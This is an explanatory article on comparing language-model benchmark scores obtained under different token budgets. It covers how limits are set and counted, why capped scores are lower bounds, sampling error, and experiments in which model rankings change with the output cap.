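# Comparing AI capability scores obtained under unequal token budgets

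## Token budgets and how they enter a capability score

AI companies, government institutes and research groups test large language models by giving them a fixed set of tasks, called a benchmark, and reporting the share each model solves as its score. Launch announcements, leaderboards and official evaluations publish these scores, and readers compare them. But a score depends on both the model and how much computation it may use on each task. Researchers call this inference compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. Evaluators mostly measure and limit it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Their limits differ about a thousandfold between well-known benchmarks, and sometimes tenfold or more on the same one.

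The token limit mattered less when models answered in a few hundred tokens. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and evaluators have begun to test agents that work on a single task for hours. Both kinds of system can solve more tasks when given more tokens. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Noam Brown concluded that a single benchmark score hides how capable a model is, along with trends that matter for safety. He expects the problem to be worst where longer reasoning, better supporting software and teams of agents keep improving performance as compute grows. He wants evaluators to publish curves of performance against compute.

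How much a larger token budget raises scores depends on the benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with unusually large budgets. Scores on some benchmarks kept rising well past the usual token limits, while scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, hardly changed.

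### Tokens, reasoning and agents

A token is often shorter than a word. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* gives "fan", "tas" and "tic" as examples. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it, and different model families use different tokenizers.

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model generates while working towards an answer, before or between the parts the user sees. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, says a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. The guide's sample usage record lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens, leaving 162 for the visible reply. OpenAI does not show customers the raw reasoning, but it bills those tokens as output.

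An agent is a model that can act as well as answer. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools such as a command line, manages the text it reads and passes on its outputs. METR is a research organisation that specialises in capability tests. Its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes building a scaffold that turns the model into an agent, then giving the agent a budget of clock time and tokens for each task. METR uses "elicitation" to mean modifying the scaffold so that the agent performs as well as it can on the tasks. Other evaluators use the word for any effort to bring out a model's best performance, which includes giving it a generous token budget.

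### Where a limit can stop a run

An agent might be given the task of repairing a software fault. The scaffold sends the model a prompt describing the fault and listing the available tools. The model reasons, then writes a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes the next command. Each call to the model is a turn. The loop continues until the agent submits its repair, and then automatic tests check whether the fault is gone. Most of the limits below are settings in Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, and UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes how they work.

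The first limit the agent can reach is the output cap, the maximum number of tokens the model may generate in one response. For OpenAI's models, the cap covers both reasoning and the visible answer. A response that reaches it comes back with the status "incomplete", and OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model has written any visible text. On a one-question test, reaching the cap ends the attempt, but an agent may lose only that turn if its scaffold can continue.

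Evaluators can also limit only the reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per call, separate from the budget for the whole attempt. The more common control is an effort setting with labels such as "low", "medium" and "high". A model on low effort tends to stop thinking earlier and submit what it has, rather than being cut off, so the log of the run shows no sign of truncation. According to UK AISI's *Options*, a list of Inspect's settings, the numerical maximum for reasoning tokens works only with Anthropic's Claude models, and the available effort levels vary by provider and model. Two models on "high" may therefore use quite different numbers of reasoning tokens.

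The context window, which is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can handle in one call, also limits a run. An agent's conversation grows with every turn and eventually fills the window. Without some remedy, the run ends there, even if token budget remains. The usual remedy is context compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier turns with a summary that the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues triggered it at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. Compaction makes attempts of many millions of tokens possible but loses whatever detail the summary leaves out.

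The remaining limits apply to the attempt as a whole:

- The total token budget is the maximum number of tokens the agent may use across all its calls.
- A turn limit caps the number of calls. Inspect also offers a message limit, which is stricter for the same number, because one turn often adds several messages to the conversation: the model's own and the results from its tools.
- A clock limit stops the run after a set time. If it counts all elapsed time, a slow or overloaded server uses up the agent's allowance. Inspect's alternative, the working limit, leaves out time spent waiting for a connection or retrying a failed request.
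- A spending limit converts tokens into money at each model's prices, so a cheaper model gets more tokens for the same two dollars.

Smaller limits can apply within these. McFadyen and colleagues ended any tool call that ran longer than 180 seconds and returned an error to the model, which could then try something else. The run continues after such a timeout, but the model cannot use any approach that needs a long calculation in a single call.

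### Two budgets of one million tokens

The meaning of a total token budget depends on what the evaluator counts, and input makes the biggest difference. The scaffold resends the conversation at each turn, so a budget on all tokens counts the model's earlier work again every time.

Some arithmetic on an invented agent shows how much this matters. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens per turn and receives 1,000 tokens of tool results back, and ignore the opening prompt. In turn *t* it reads 2,000(*t* − 1) tokens. After *n* turns it has read 1,000*n*(*n* − 1) tokens and written 1,000*n*, which makes 1,000*n*² altogether. A budget of one million on all tokens therefore stops this agent in its 32nd turn. A budget of one million on output alone lasts for 1,000 turns. (By then the conversation would be two million tokens long, so the agent could only get there with compaction.)

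Inspect counts all tokens by default, but an evaluator can switch to output only or write a formula. The example formula in UK AISI's documentation counts a tenth of the input plus all of the output. Under that formula, the invented agent uses up its one million tokens in its 96th turn, compared with 32 turns when all tokens count and 1,000 when only output counts.

The case for weighting is that model providers cache the part of a conversation they have already processed and charge less to use it again. The discount varies a good deal. In its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), lists that model's cached input at $0.0145 per million tokens and its uncached input at $1.74, a factor of 120. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini the factor is 10, so no single weight can match both. CAISI set its agents' budgets in "weighted tokens",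 at one million for two benchmarks and 500,000 for a third. The budgets of McFadyen and colleagues count input, output and reasoning at full weight, so one million tokens in their budgets is a different quantity from one million in CAISI's.

Tokenizers add a smaller discrepancy. In *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, the AI company Nous Research compared the length of models' responses with the number of tokens billed for them. In its 2025 data, models with public weights produced roughly 3 to 3.4 characters per token, so the same token budget would hold slightly different amounts of text depending on the model. The same check is impossible for most closed models because their developers release only a summary or a condensed version of the reasoning. Nous Research used the billed total for these models because the separate counts of reasoning tokens that providers report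 were unreliable. Some covered only the released version of the reasoning, and others exceeded the length of the whole response.

Those measurements also show that models use different amounts of the same token allowance. On the same questions, open-weight models used about 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The gap between two models can be larger on a single problem. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b both answered 220 to a question about the number of apples on six trees, but DeepSeek-R1-0528 used 3,104 reasoning tokens on average and gpt-oss-120b used 268.

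### How a stopped run is scored

With a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens on that problem, the OpenAI model would answer as before. DeepSeek's model would reach the limit about a third of the way through an average attempt, before submitting an answer, and would be scored as failing a problem it can solve.

Most benchmarks score each task as 1 or 0, and when a run hits a limit, the scorer usually judges whatever the model has produced so far. According to UK AISI's documentation, such runs still receive a score, "albeit nearly always as 'incorrect'". That zero counts the same in the average as a zero from a run that finished with a wrong answer. A few tests give partial credit. For example, UK AISI scores The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, by progress through 32 steps, so an agent keeps credit for the steps it completed before its budget ran out.

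McFadyen and colleagues published a breakdown of how runs ended, which is usually omitted. In one of their two conditions, the software showed the model whether each submission was correct and let it try again. A run could end with a correct answer, with the model repeating the same wrong answer, or with the token budget exhausted.

| Benchmark | Budget per attempt | Correct | Repeated answer | Budget exhausted |
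|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 30 million | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |

Agents failed about a third of the time on both SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench, but an ordinary results table would not show why the failed runs ended. On SWE-Bench Pro the agents had nearly always run out of new answers, whereas well over a third of the failed runs on TerminalBench ended because the agent had used up its ten million tokens. Statisticians call such a run censored, because it shows that ten million tokens were not enough but not whether the agent would have succeeded with more.

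Nous Research avoided truncation by choosing questions that models could solve within its limit of 30,000 tokens and leaving out harder competition problems that would have taken some models past it. This allows a clean comparison of how many tokens models use, but only on problems easy enough for the limit not to matter. Reporting the truncated runs would take less work and lose less information. Evaluators who use Inspect already have the figures, because it logs the limit, the usage and the number of turns for each attempt.

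### The limits behind published scores

McFadyen and colleagues also collected the limits that earlier evaluations of their benchmarks had used and converted them to tokens per attempt.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Limit as published | Converted to tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Replies in medical conversations | 16,000 output tokens | 16,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert-written questions from many fields | 16,000–64,000 output tokens | 64,000 |
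| FrontierMath | Solves hard mathematics problems, with code | 1 million total tokens | 1 million |
| TerminalBench | Completes tasks at a command line | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours | 932,000 to 7.3 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes real software projects | 50–250 turns | 473,000 to 16 million |

The upper figure for SWE-Bench Pro is a thousand times the figure for HealthBench. Much of that gap is reasonable, since replying to a patient takes less work than changing a large program. But the small limits can still be tight for a model that reasons at length. OpenAI advises developers new to its reasoning models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens per response, which is more than HealthBench allows.

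The converted figures are estimates of uneven quality. For the two question-and-answer benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues treat a cap on output tokens as if it were a cap on total tokens, which makes little difference when a model answers a short question in one call. The two software benchmarks had no token limit, so they took their own runs, added up the tokens each had used by the time the published time or turn limit would have applied, averaged the totals within each model and took the median across models. Faster or wordier models would have produced different figures, and the study uses these only as reference points. A fivefold increase in turns, from 50 to 250, multiplied the tokens by about 34, which supports the arithmetic on re-reading.

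Limits on the same benchmark also change over time. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, once gave models 100,000 tokens per problem and later raised this to a million, so two FrontierMath scores from different years may come from budgets that differ by a factor of ten. Readers often can't allow for such differences because most evaluators don't state the limit. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources for the benchmarks they studied, including research papers, developers' own reports and prominent leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 gave no clock limit and 57 gave no turn limit. Some of those evaluations may have had no such limit, but readers can't tell this from the published score.

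## What follows from two scores obtained under different caps

Even when evaluators publish their limits, the limits often differ. Suppose one evaluator stops model A after one million tokens per task, and another stops model B after ten million on the same benchmark. Whether the two scores are enough to rank the models depends on which model scored higher.

### Why a score under a cap is a lower bound

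Imagine picking a task from the benchmark at random and letting a model work on it without any limit. Let *T* be the number of tokens the model has used when it first reaches a correct solution, and let *T* be infinite if it never reaches one. *T* differs between tasks. It also differs between runs on the same task, because models generate text partly at random. The model's score at a budget of *b* tokens is the probability that it needs *b* tokens or fewer:

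*S*(*b*) = P(*T* ≤ *b*)

The graph of *S* against *b* is the model's capability curve.

In a hypothetical benchmark of five tasks, a model would need 300,000, 800,000, 4 million and 25 million tokens to solve four of them, and could never solve the fifth. It scores 40% with a cap of one million tokens, 60% with ten million and 80% with 100 million. The one-million cap censors three of the five runs, so the evaluator learns only that their *T* is above one million.

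A larger cap can add solved tasks but can't take any away, so a score under a cap is a lower bound on the model's score at any larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues build their curves the same way, counting each run as zero until it first earns its final credit. They call scores from budgets that are too small "budget-censored lower bounds".

Researchers who compare numerical optimisers, programs that search for the lowest value of a function, have long had the same problem, though they count function evaluations instead of tokens. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a platform for such comparisons, treats a run that misses its target as giving only a lower bound on its runtime. It still includes that run in the denominator when calculating the share of problems solved within a budget. An evaluator who instead dropped the three censored runs from the example above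 would report a score of 100%.

### Comparing a small cap with a large one

Write A(*b*) and B(*b*) for the two models' scores at budget *b*. An evaluator has tested A at a small cap *b*₁ and B at a larger cap *b*₂. Now choose any budget *b* from *b*₁ to *b*₂. A would score at least A(*b*₁) there, because *b* is no smaller than the cap A had. B would score at most B(*b*₂), because *b* is no larger than the cap B had. Subtracting one from the other gives

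A(*b*) − B(*b*) ≥ A(*b*₁) − B(*b*₂)

When both systems have the same budget, anywhere from *b*₁ to *b*₂, A's lead over B is therefore at least A's published score minus B's. If A's published score is at least as high as B's despite its smaller cap, A also scores at least as high as B at every budget in that range.

Suppose A scored 55% at one million tokens and B scored 50% at ten million. B would have scored at most 50% with only one million tokens, and A would have scored at least 55% with ten million. A therefore leads by at least 5 points at both budgets and at any budget in between, and we can conclude this without rerunning either model.

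In a companion paper on running such experiments, Hansen, Tušar and colleagues (2016) give a stricter rule: algorithms are comparable only up to the smallest budget any of them received. In this example, the rule would end the comparison at one million tokens. That makes sense for measuring the size of the gap, since nobody has observed A beyond that point. But A's lead holds up to ten million tokens, because its score can't fall below 55% with a larger budget.

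Outside that range, the two scores don't show whether A or B is ahead. B might solve 45% of the tasks within 100,000 tokens and then improve slowly, while A solves almost nothing until it has used 500,000. B would then be well ahead at small budgets. At large budgets, A might level off at 56% while B climbs to 70% at 100 million tokens. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013), on algorithms whose running time varies at random, shows that such curves do cross in practice. It compares two algorithms on the same problem, and which one looks better depends on when the experimenter stops them.

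Now suppose A scored 42% at one million tokens, and B again scored 50% at ten million. The difference is −8 points, and the models could be in either order at either budget. All four combinations in this table fit the published scores, which are the 42% and the 50% in every row:

| Possible order | A at 1 million | B at 1 million | A at 10 million | B at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ahead at both | 42% | 35% | 55% | 50% |
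| B ahead at both | 42% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| A ahead at 1 million, B at 10 million | 42% | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| B ahead at 1 million, A at 10 million | 42% | 47% | 55% | 50% |

The inequality still limits B's possible lead. At any equal budget from one to ten million tokens, A scores at least 42% and B at most 50%, so B leads by at most 8 points. Treating the published gap as B's advantage therefore assumes the largest lead consistent with the scores. The scores set no comparable limit on A's lead, which could be 30 points.

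### How much A would have to gain

To draw level with B at ten million tokens, A would have to gain 8 points from a tenfold increase in its budget. For other pairs of caps, the gain that A needs per tenfold increase is

(B(*b*₂) − A(*b*₁)) / log₁₀(*b*₂/*b*₁)

If B's cap had been four million tokens, for example, A would need to gain about 13 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If B's cap had been 100 million, a gain of 4 points would be enough.

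Which model was ahead at one million tokens depends on how much B gained between one and ten million. If B gained more than 8 points, it scored below 42% at one million, and A was ahead there. The same 8-point threshold applies to A's gain when comparing the two models at ten million tokens.

Without either curve, a reader can guess whether A would overtake B from how much other models gained on the same benchmark. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues measured an average gain of about 12 points between one and ten million tokens. At that rate, A would reach 54% and overtake B. On SWE-Bench Pro, they measured a gain of 0.27 points between 16 and 30 million tokens, or about 1 point per tenfold increase. At that rate, A would reach 43% and stay behind B.

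Both estimates are still guesses, and the SWE-Bench Pro figure is the weaker one. It measures the gain after models have already had 16 million tokens, and A might gain much more between one and ten million. The FrontierMath figure covers the right range, but McFadyen and colleagues report it as 11.7 ± 11.0 points, so the uncertainty is nearly as large as the gain. It also rests on only twelve tasks, each worth more than 8 points.

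The average gain across other models can also be wrong for A. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving, so the average probably understates A's gain if A is recent and overstates it if A is old. Agents in that study could also submit many answers per attempt, so some of their gains may have come from retries that a single-submission test would not allow.

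### Counting the stopped runs

An evaluator can often narrow this down by reporting how many of A's runs reached the cap. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) divides the outcomes of a run under a token cap into a correct answer, an incorrect answer, and no answer by the time the tokens run out. It illustrates these with three responses by Qwen3-8B to the same question, which asks for the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another contained an arithmetic slip and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing small primes when it reached the cap of 4,096. In the notation used above, *T* is 1,478 for the first response, infinite for the second, and unknown but above 4,096 for the third.

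Only unfinished runs can change from failure to success under a larger cap, provided the other runs would have ended as they did. If *U* is the share of A's runs that were unfinished at *b*₁, then at any larger budget

A(*b*₁) ≤ A(*b*) ≤ A(*b*₁) + *U*

A scored 42% at one million tokens, and B scored 50% at ten million. If 5% of A's runs reached the cap, A can't score above 47% at any budget, so B is ahead at ten million. If 30% reached it, A could score anywhere from 42% to 72% at ten million, so either could be ahead. B is certain to be ahead only if fewer than 8% of A's runs reached the cap, because the scores are 8 percentage points apart.

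The same reasoning can extend the first example beyond ten million tokens. If fewer than 5% of B's runs reached its cap, more tokens can't raise B's score from 50% to 55%, so A stays ahead however many tokens both models receive.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a test in which language models judge whether a solution's reasoning is sound. A judge that runs out of tokens gives no verdict, and the solution may count as a failure even though no judge rejected it. The paper recalculates the scores with every unfinished judgment counted as an approval. The judges' token limit can have lowered the original scores by at most the difference between the two results.

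Such a bound can be far above the true gain. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes two agents, Model E, which typically used up its whole budget on the tasks it failed, and Model F, which usually gave up long before. A substantially larger budget hardly improved Model E's success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, although counting stopped runs would suggest that it had much more to gain than Model F. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports a more mixed result. Of 60 runs, 21 ended because the agent had used up its budget. When the researchers repeated those 21 runs without stopping them, some agents improved substantially and others did not.

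The share of unfinished runs also varies with the model. Jiang and colleagues collected ten responses from each of ten model configurations to 2,787 competition mathematics questions. The weaker configurations mostly failed by giving wrong answers. Most of the stronger ones wrote longer responses and more often failed by running out of tokens, but the highest-scoring one wrote short responses and rarely reached the cap. In that experiment, a larger cap would have left most of the weaker models' failures unchanged, while some of the stronger models had more room to improve.

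### When the inference fails

Everything so far assumes that scores never fall as the budget grows, which follows from the definition of *T* because a task counts as solved from the first correct solution onwards. But many tests score the final answer, and a model with tokens left may replace a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission of each run, instead of crediting any correct one, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. *Brief Is Better* (2026) also reports that larger reasoning budgets did not consistently help models choose the right software function. In the first example, B would be ahead at ten million tokens if A's score fell from 55% to below 50% between one and ten million.

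A model may also work differently if it is told its cap. An agent told it has one million tokens might submit a rough solution early, while the same agent told it has ten million might spend the first two million exploring. *T* then depends on the cap, so the first million tokens of a ten-million-token run no longer show how the agent would do under a one-million cap. The basic inequality still holds if each model scores at least as well when told of a larger cap as when told of a smaller one. This should be true of an agent that plans well, but may not be if the agent wastes the extra tokens.

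The bound from unfinished runs is less reliable. An agent that knows it has one million tokens might settle for a wrong answer after 600,000. The run is logged as finished, but with a larger cap the agent might have kept working and found the right answer. A's score at ten million tokens could then be higher than A(*b*₁) + *U*.

The two tests also have to use the same tasks, scaffold, token-counting method and number of attempts per task. If the tasks differ, a 5-point lead may only mean that A had the easier set. If the scaffolds differ, each curve describes a combination of model and software, and the models alone may rank differently. A score that counts the best of ten attempts per task is not comparable with a score from a single attempt.

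If two caps count different tokens, the model with the smaller published cap may have had the larger allowance. Suppose A's cap of one million covers only output tokens and B's cap of ten million covers all tokens. The invented agent from the previous section would reach A's cap after 1,000 turns and B's after 100. A's score of 55% against B's 50% would then no longer show that A was ahead at any equal budget.

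### How sampling error changes the first example

The calculations above also treat the published scores as exact, but each is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. Suppose each model attempted 100 tasks once, and the two samples were independent. The 95% margin of error is then about 10 points on each score. For the difference between them it is about 14 points:

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/100 + 0.50 × 0.50/100) ≈ 0.138

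A's lead of 5 points therefore has a confidence interval from −9 to +19. The lower end belongs on the right-hand side of the inequality, so with 100 tasks the cautious conclusion is that A trails B by no more than 9 points at any budget between one and ten million tokens. A could be ahead throughout that range, but the data don't establish it. In the second example, the same uncertainty means that B's lead could be as large as 22 points, whereas the published scores suggested a maximum of 8.

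With independent samples, each model would have to attempt about 770 tasks before a 5-point lead was clearly above zero. Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because tasks that both solve or both fail no longer add noise to the difference. Suppose that out of 100 shared tasks, both models solve 45, only A solves 10, only B solves 5 and neither solves 40. The scores are again 55% and 50%, but the margin of error on the difference falls to about 7.5 points. The interval still includes zero, though about 230 shared tasks would exclude it if the proportions stayed the same. Running each task several times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but it does not make up for having too few tasks.

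Very small benchmarks can fail to detect large differences. Hansen and colleagues point out that four successes in 15 runs do not differ significantly from none in 15 at the usual 5% level.

### Which claims the scores support

The next table applies the inequality to five claims that readers make from tables of scores, assuming that the conditions hold and that sampling error is small.

| Claim | A 55% at 1 million, B 50% at 10 million | A 42% at 1 million, B 50% at 10 million |
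|---|---|---|
| A is better at this budget | Yes, at any budget from 1 to 10 million | Unknown; B leads by at most 8 points |
| A is better at any budget | Unknown below 1 million and above 10 million | Unknown |
| A is cheaper | Yes, in tokens, for reaching scores above 50% and up to 55% | Unknown |
| A is below a threshold of 60% | Only up to 1 million tokens | Only up to 1 million tokens |
| A is some months behind B | No, from 1 to 10 million tokens | Possible, but the gap gives only a maximum |

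The claim about cost holds for a narrow range of scores. In the first example, A reached 55% with a cap of one million tokens, and B had not reached it with ten million. A therefore needs less than a tenth of the tokens B would need to score 55%. But B may have reached 50% after only 200,000 tokens and then stopped improving, while A needed 900,000 to get that far. B would then need fewer tokens than A to score 50%. Comparing costs also requires token prices, and A's advantage at 55% may disappear if its tokens cost more than ten times as much as B's.

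A capped score can show that a single model would exceed a threshold with a larger budget, but it can't by itself show that the model would stay below it. If a model scores above 60% with one million tokens, it will also do so with any larger budget. If it scores 55%, it is below the threshold at one million tokens and at smaller budgets, but it may pass with two million. To rule that out, the evaluator needs evidence about scores at larger budgets. It would be enough to know that fewer than 5% of the runs were unfinished, provided the model would not have worked differently under a larger cap, because the score would stay below 60% even if all the unfinished runs succeeded.

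To say that one model is months behind another, an analyst also has to estimate how fast scores improve. Suppose scores on the benchmark rise by 2 points a month. In the second example, B leads by at most 8 points at an equal budget, so A is at most four months behind and may not be behind at all. The four-month maximum assumes that the monthly rate was measured at the same budget as the gap. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained more from extra tokens on some benchmarks, including FrontierMath and TerminalBench, so scores there may rise by 2 points a month at one million tokens and by 4 at ten million. An 8-point gap would then equal four months of progress at the smaller budget and two at the larger.

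## Experiments that vary the output cap on single-answer questions

The simplest way to find out whether language models' capability curves cross is to test the models on exam-style questions under different output caps, allowing one response per question. Verma (2026) did this in *Inference for Reasoning Models* with one small model, Qwen3-8B, on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. With a cap of eight tokens, the model scored 0.08% because no response could finish. With 256 tokens, it scored 51.55%, although the cap still cut off 59.2% of responses. (These figures add up to more than 100% because some responses gave the right answer before they were cut off.) With 1,024 tokens, it scored about 93%, and raising the cap to 4,096 made no real difference because the average response used fewer than 300 tokens.

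### Rankings that change with the cap

Testing several models this way shows whether the cap also changes their ranking. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) compared four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters: LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen-3 32B and LLaMA-3.3 70B. The models were tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each). Each model answered every question under seven caps, doubling from 64 to 4,096 tokens, for 56,476 responses in all. A response that reached the cap before giving a final answer counted as wrong.

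The table lists the top two models at four of the caps. The last column gives the result of McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the questions that exactly one of them answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Cap | First | Second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | p < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% | Not significant |
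| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% | p < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3 8B, 13.5% | p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 512 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 30.0% | p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | p < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | Not significant |
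| GPQA-Diamond | 256 | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 4.5% | Not significant |
| GPQA-Diamond | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | p < 0.05 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | p < 0.01 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | Not significant |

Only GSM8K shows a clear reversal. LLaMA-3.3 70B led by 14 points at 256 tokens, but at 4,096 it scored 77.6%, about 17 points behind GPT-OSS 20B. On MATH-500, LLaMA-3.3 70B had large leads up to 1,024 tokens, but GPT-OSS 20B's lead at 4,096 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). On GPQA, the final lead is two questions. The smallest model's first place there at 512 tokens is also weak evidence, because it is one of twelve tests and would not be significant after correcting for that. Its score of 21.2% is below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the ranking at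 that cap probably depends more on which models finished their answers than on scientific knowledge. The paper's abstract claims reversals at p < 0.01 on all three benchmarks, which is more than the table supports.

The leader at a given cap also depends on the benchmark. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led by 12 points on GSM8K but trailed by 15 on MATH-500. Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found differences between benchmarks when they trained a program on the two mathematics benchmarks to pick a model for each question and cap. On GPQA, its picks scored an average of 22.9% over all seven caps, compared with 24.2% when the program had no information about the cap and 23.4% for always picking GPT-OSS 20B. A curve measured on one benchmark may therefore predict results on another poorly.

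### Answers cut off before they finish

At 4,096 tokens, the cap still cut off 59.7% of Qwen-3 32B's answers on GPQA, but only 0.5% of LLaMA-3.3 70B's. If the finished answers stayed the same, a larger cap could raise LLaMA-3.3 70B's score to 50.5% at most. Qwen-3 32B got 46 right and 25 wrong on the 71 questions that all four models completed, so its score on the full set with unlimited tokens could be anywhere from 23% to 87%. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the GPQA ranking at 4,096 tokens about where Qwen-3 32B would rank with a larger cap.

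Guedes de Souza and Panisson tried to separate reasoning from truncation by scoring the same responses in three ways. Standard scoring includes every question and counts unfinished answers as wrong. The second score covers only the questions each model completed. This inflates the scores of models that write at length, because they tend to finish the questions they find easy, and it compares models on different questions. The third score covers only the questions all four models completed, so every model is compared on the same set, but that set depends largely on which questions the wordiest model finished.

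The effect on GPQA is large. GPT-OSS 20B scored 51.0% on all 198 questions and 85.9% on the 71 that every model completed, so the selected questions were far easier for it. These percentages correspond to 101 right answers overall and 61 on the selected questions, which leaves 40 on the other 127. LLaMA-3.3 70B had 99 right overall. If Qwen-3 32B came second on the selected questions, as the paper implies, LLaMA-3.3 70B had at most 46 right there and at least 53 on the rest. In that case, GPT-OSS 20B led by at least 15 on the selected questions, and LLaMA-3.3 70B led by at least 13 on the others. The comparison on common questions is fair for those 71 but would be misleading if applied to the whole benchmark.

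On MATH-500, the leading model depends on which score is used. At a cap of 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B came first on all questions with about 71%, while Qwen-3 32B came first on the commonly completed questions with 86.7%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson regard both scores as legitimate, describing the first as the ability to answer within the budget and the second as the ability to answer given enough tokens. The second description goes too far, because Qwen-3 32B's 86.7% comes from questions that needed few tokens, and only a rerun with a larger cap would show how it does on the others.

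Scoring only completed answers can also miss a gain from a higher cap. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), a study of models that process many items in one prompt, raised the cap for one Qwen model from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. In its main setting, far fewer runs ended without a valid output, and accuracy over all runs rose. Accuracy among valid outputs stayed about the same because the extra successes came from runs that had produced no valid output under the lower cap.

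Uneven truncation can affect comparisons between languages as well as between models. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* reports that turning on a model's thinking mode under the same cap raised the truncation rate for English answers from 27.9% to 86.7%. For Turkish versions of the same thirty problems, the rate with thinking mode on reached only 39.9%.

A moderately larger cap often prevents responses from being cut off. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested small models on auction bids. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, four of them hit it in 70–87% of decisions, while Granite-8B never did. With 4,096 tokens, none of the five models tested hit the cap in more than 7% of decisions. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) used a cap of 65,536 tokens and found only 31 cut-off responses among 45,000. Of those, 25 were stuck repeating the same text, which more tokens would probably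 not have fixed.

### Right at a small cap, wrong at a larger one

In the four-model experiment, Guedes de Souza and Panisson counted the questions that a model answered correctly at one cap and incorrectly at a larger one. The share ranged from 3.6% for GPT-OSS 20B on GSM8K to 25.8% for LLaMA-3 8B on GPQA. Truncation caused some of these reversals, since a response can fit its cap in one run and overrun a larger cap in the next. When they counted only finished responses, LLaMA-3 8B's share on GPQA fell to 19.1% and Qwen-3 32B's share on GSM8K fell from 11.7% to 3.3%, but LLaMA-3.3 70B's share on MATH-500 fell only from 10.6% to 10.3%. They also found 1,193 pairs of finished responses in which the one under the smaller cap was right and the one under the larger cap was wrong, which they call overthinking and a "genuine reasoning failure".

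The experiment's design makes that doubtful. The prompts did not mention the cap, so the models could not adapt to it. The experiment also used temperature zero, at which a model always picks its most probable next token. In principle, a response that finishes in 700 tokens under a cap of 1,024 should be identical under a cap of 4,096. If it differs, something other than extra room for thought has changed it.

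Small variations in the computation are a likely cause. Verma ran one fixed prompt at temperature zero, alone and in batches of different sizes, and in a batch of eight the response diverged from the one produced alone at the 58th token. Guedes de Souza and Panisson sent their questions to commercial services, using three different providers for LLaMA-3 8B, which accounts for 712 of the 1,193 pairs. Differences between providers can't explain all the pairs, since the two models that came from a single provider account for another 403. LLaMA-3 8B's overall GSM8K score fell only from 68.7% to 67.0% between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, which is within the margin of error, so new right answers must have made up for most of the lost ones, as random variation would produce. When Verma made the same comparison with Qwen3-8B on a single system, only seven of 1,319 answers changed, one of them from right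 to wrong.

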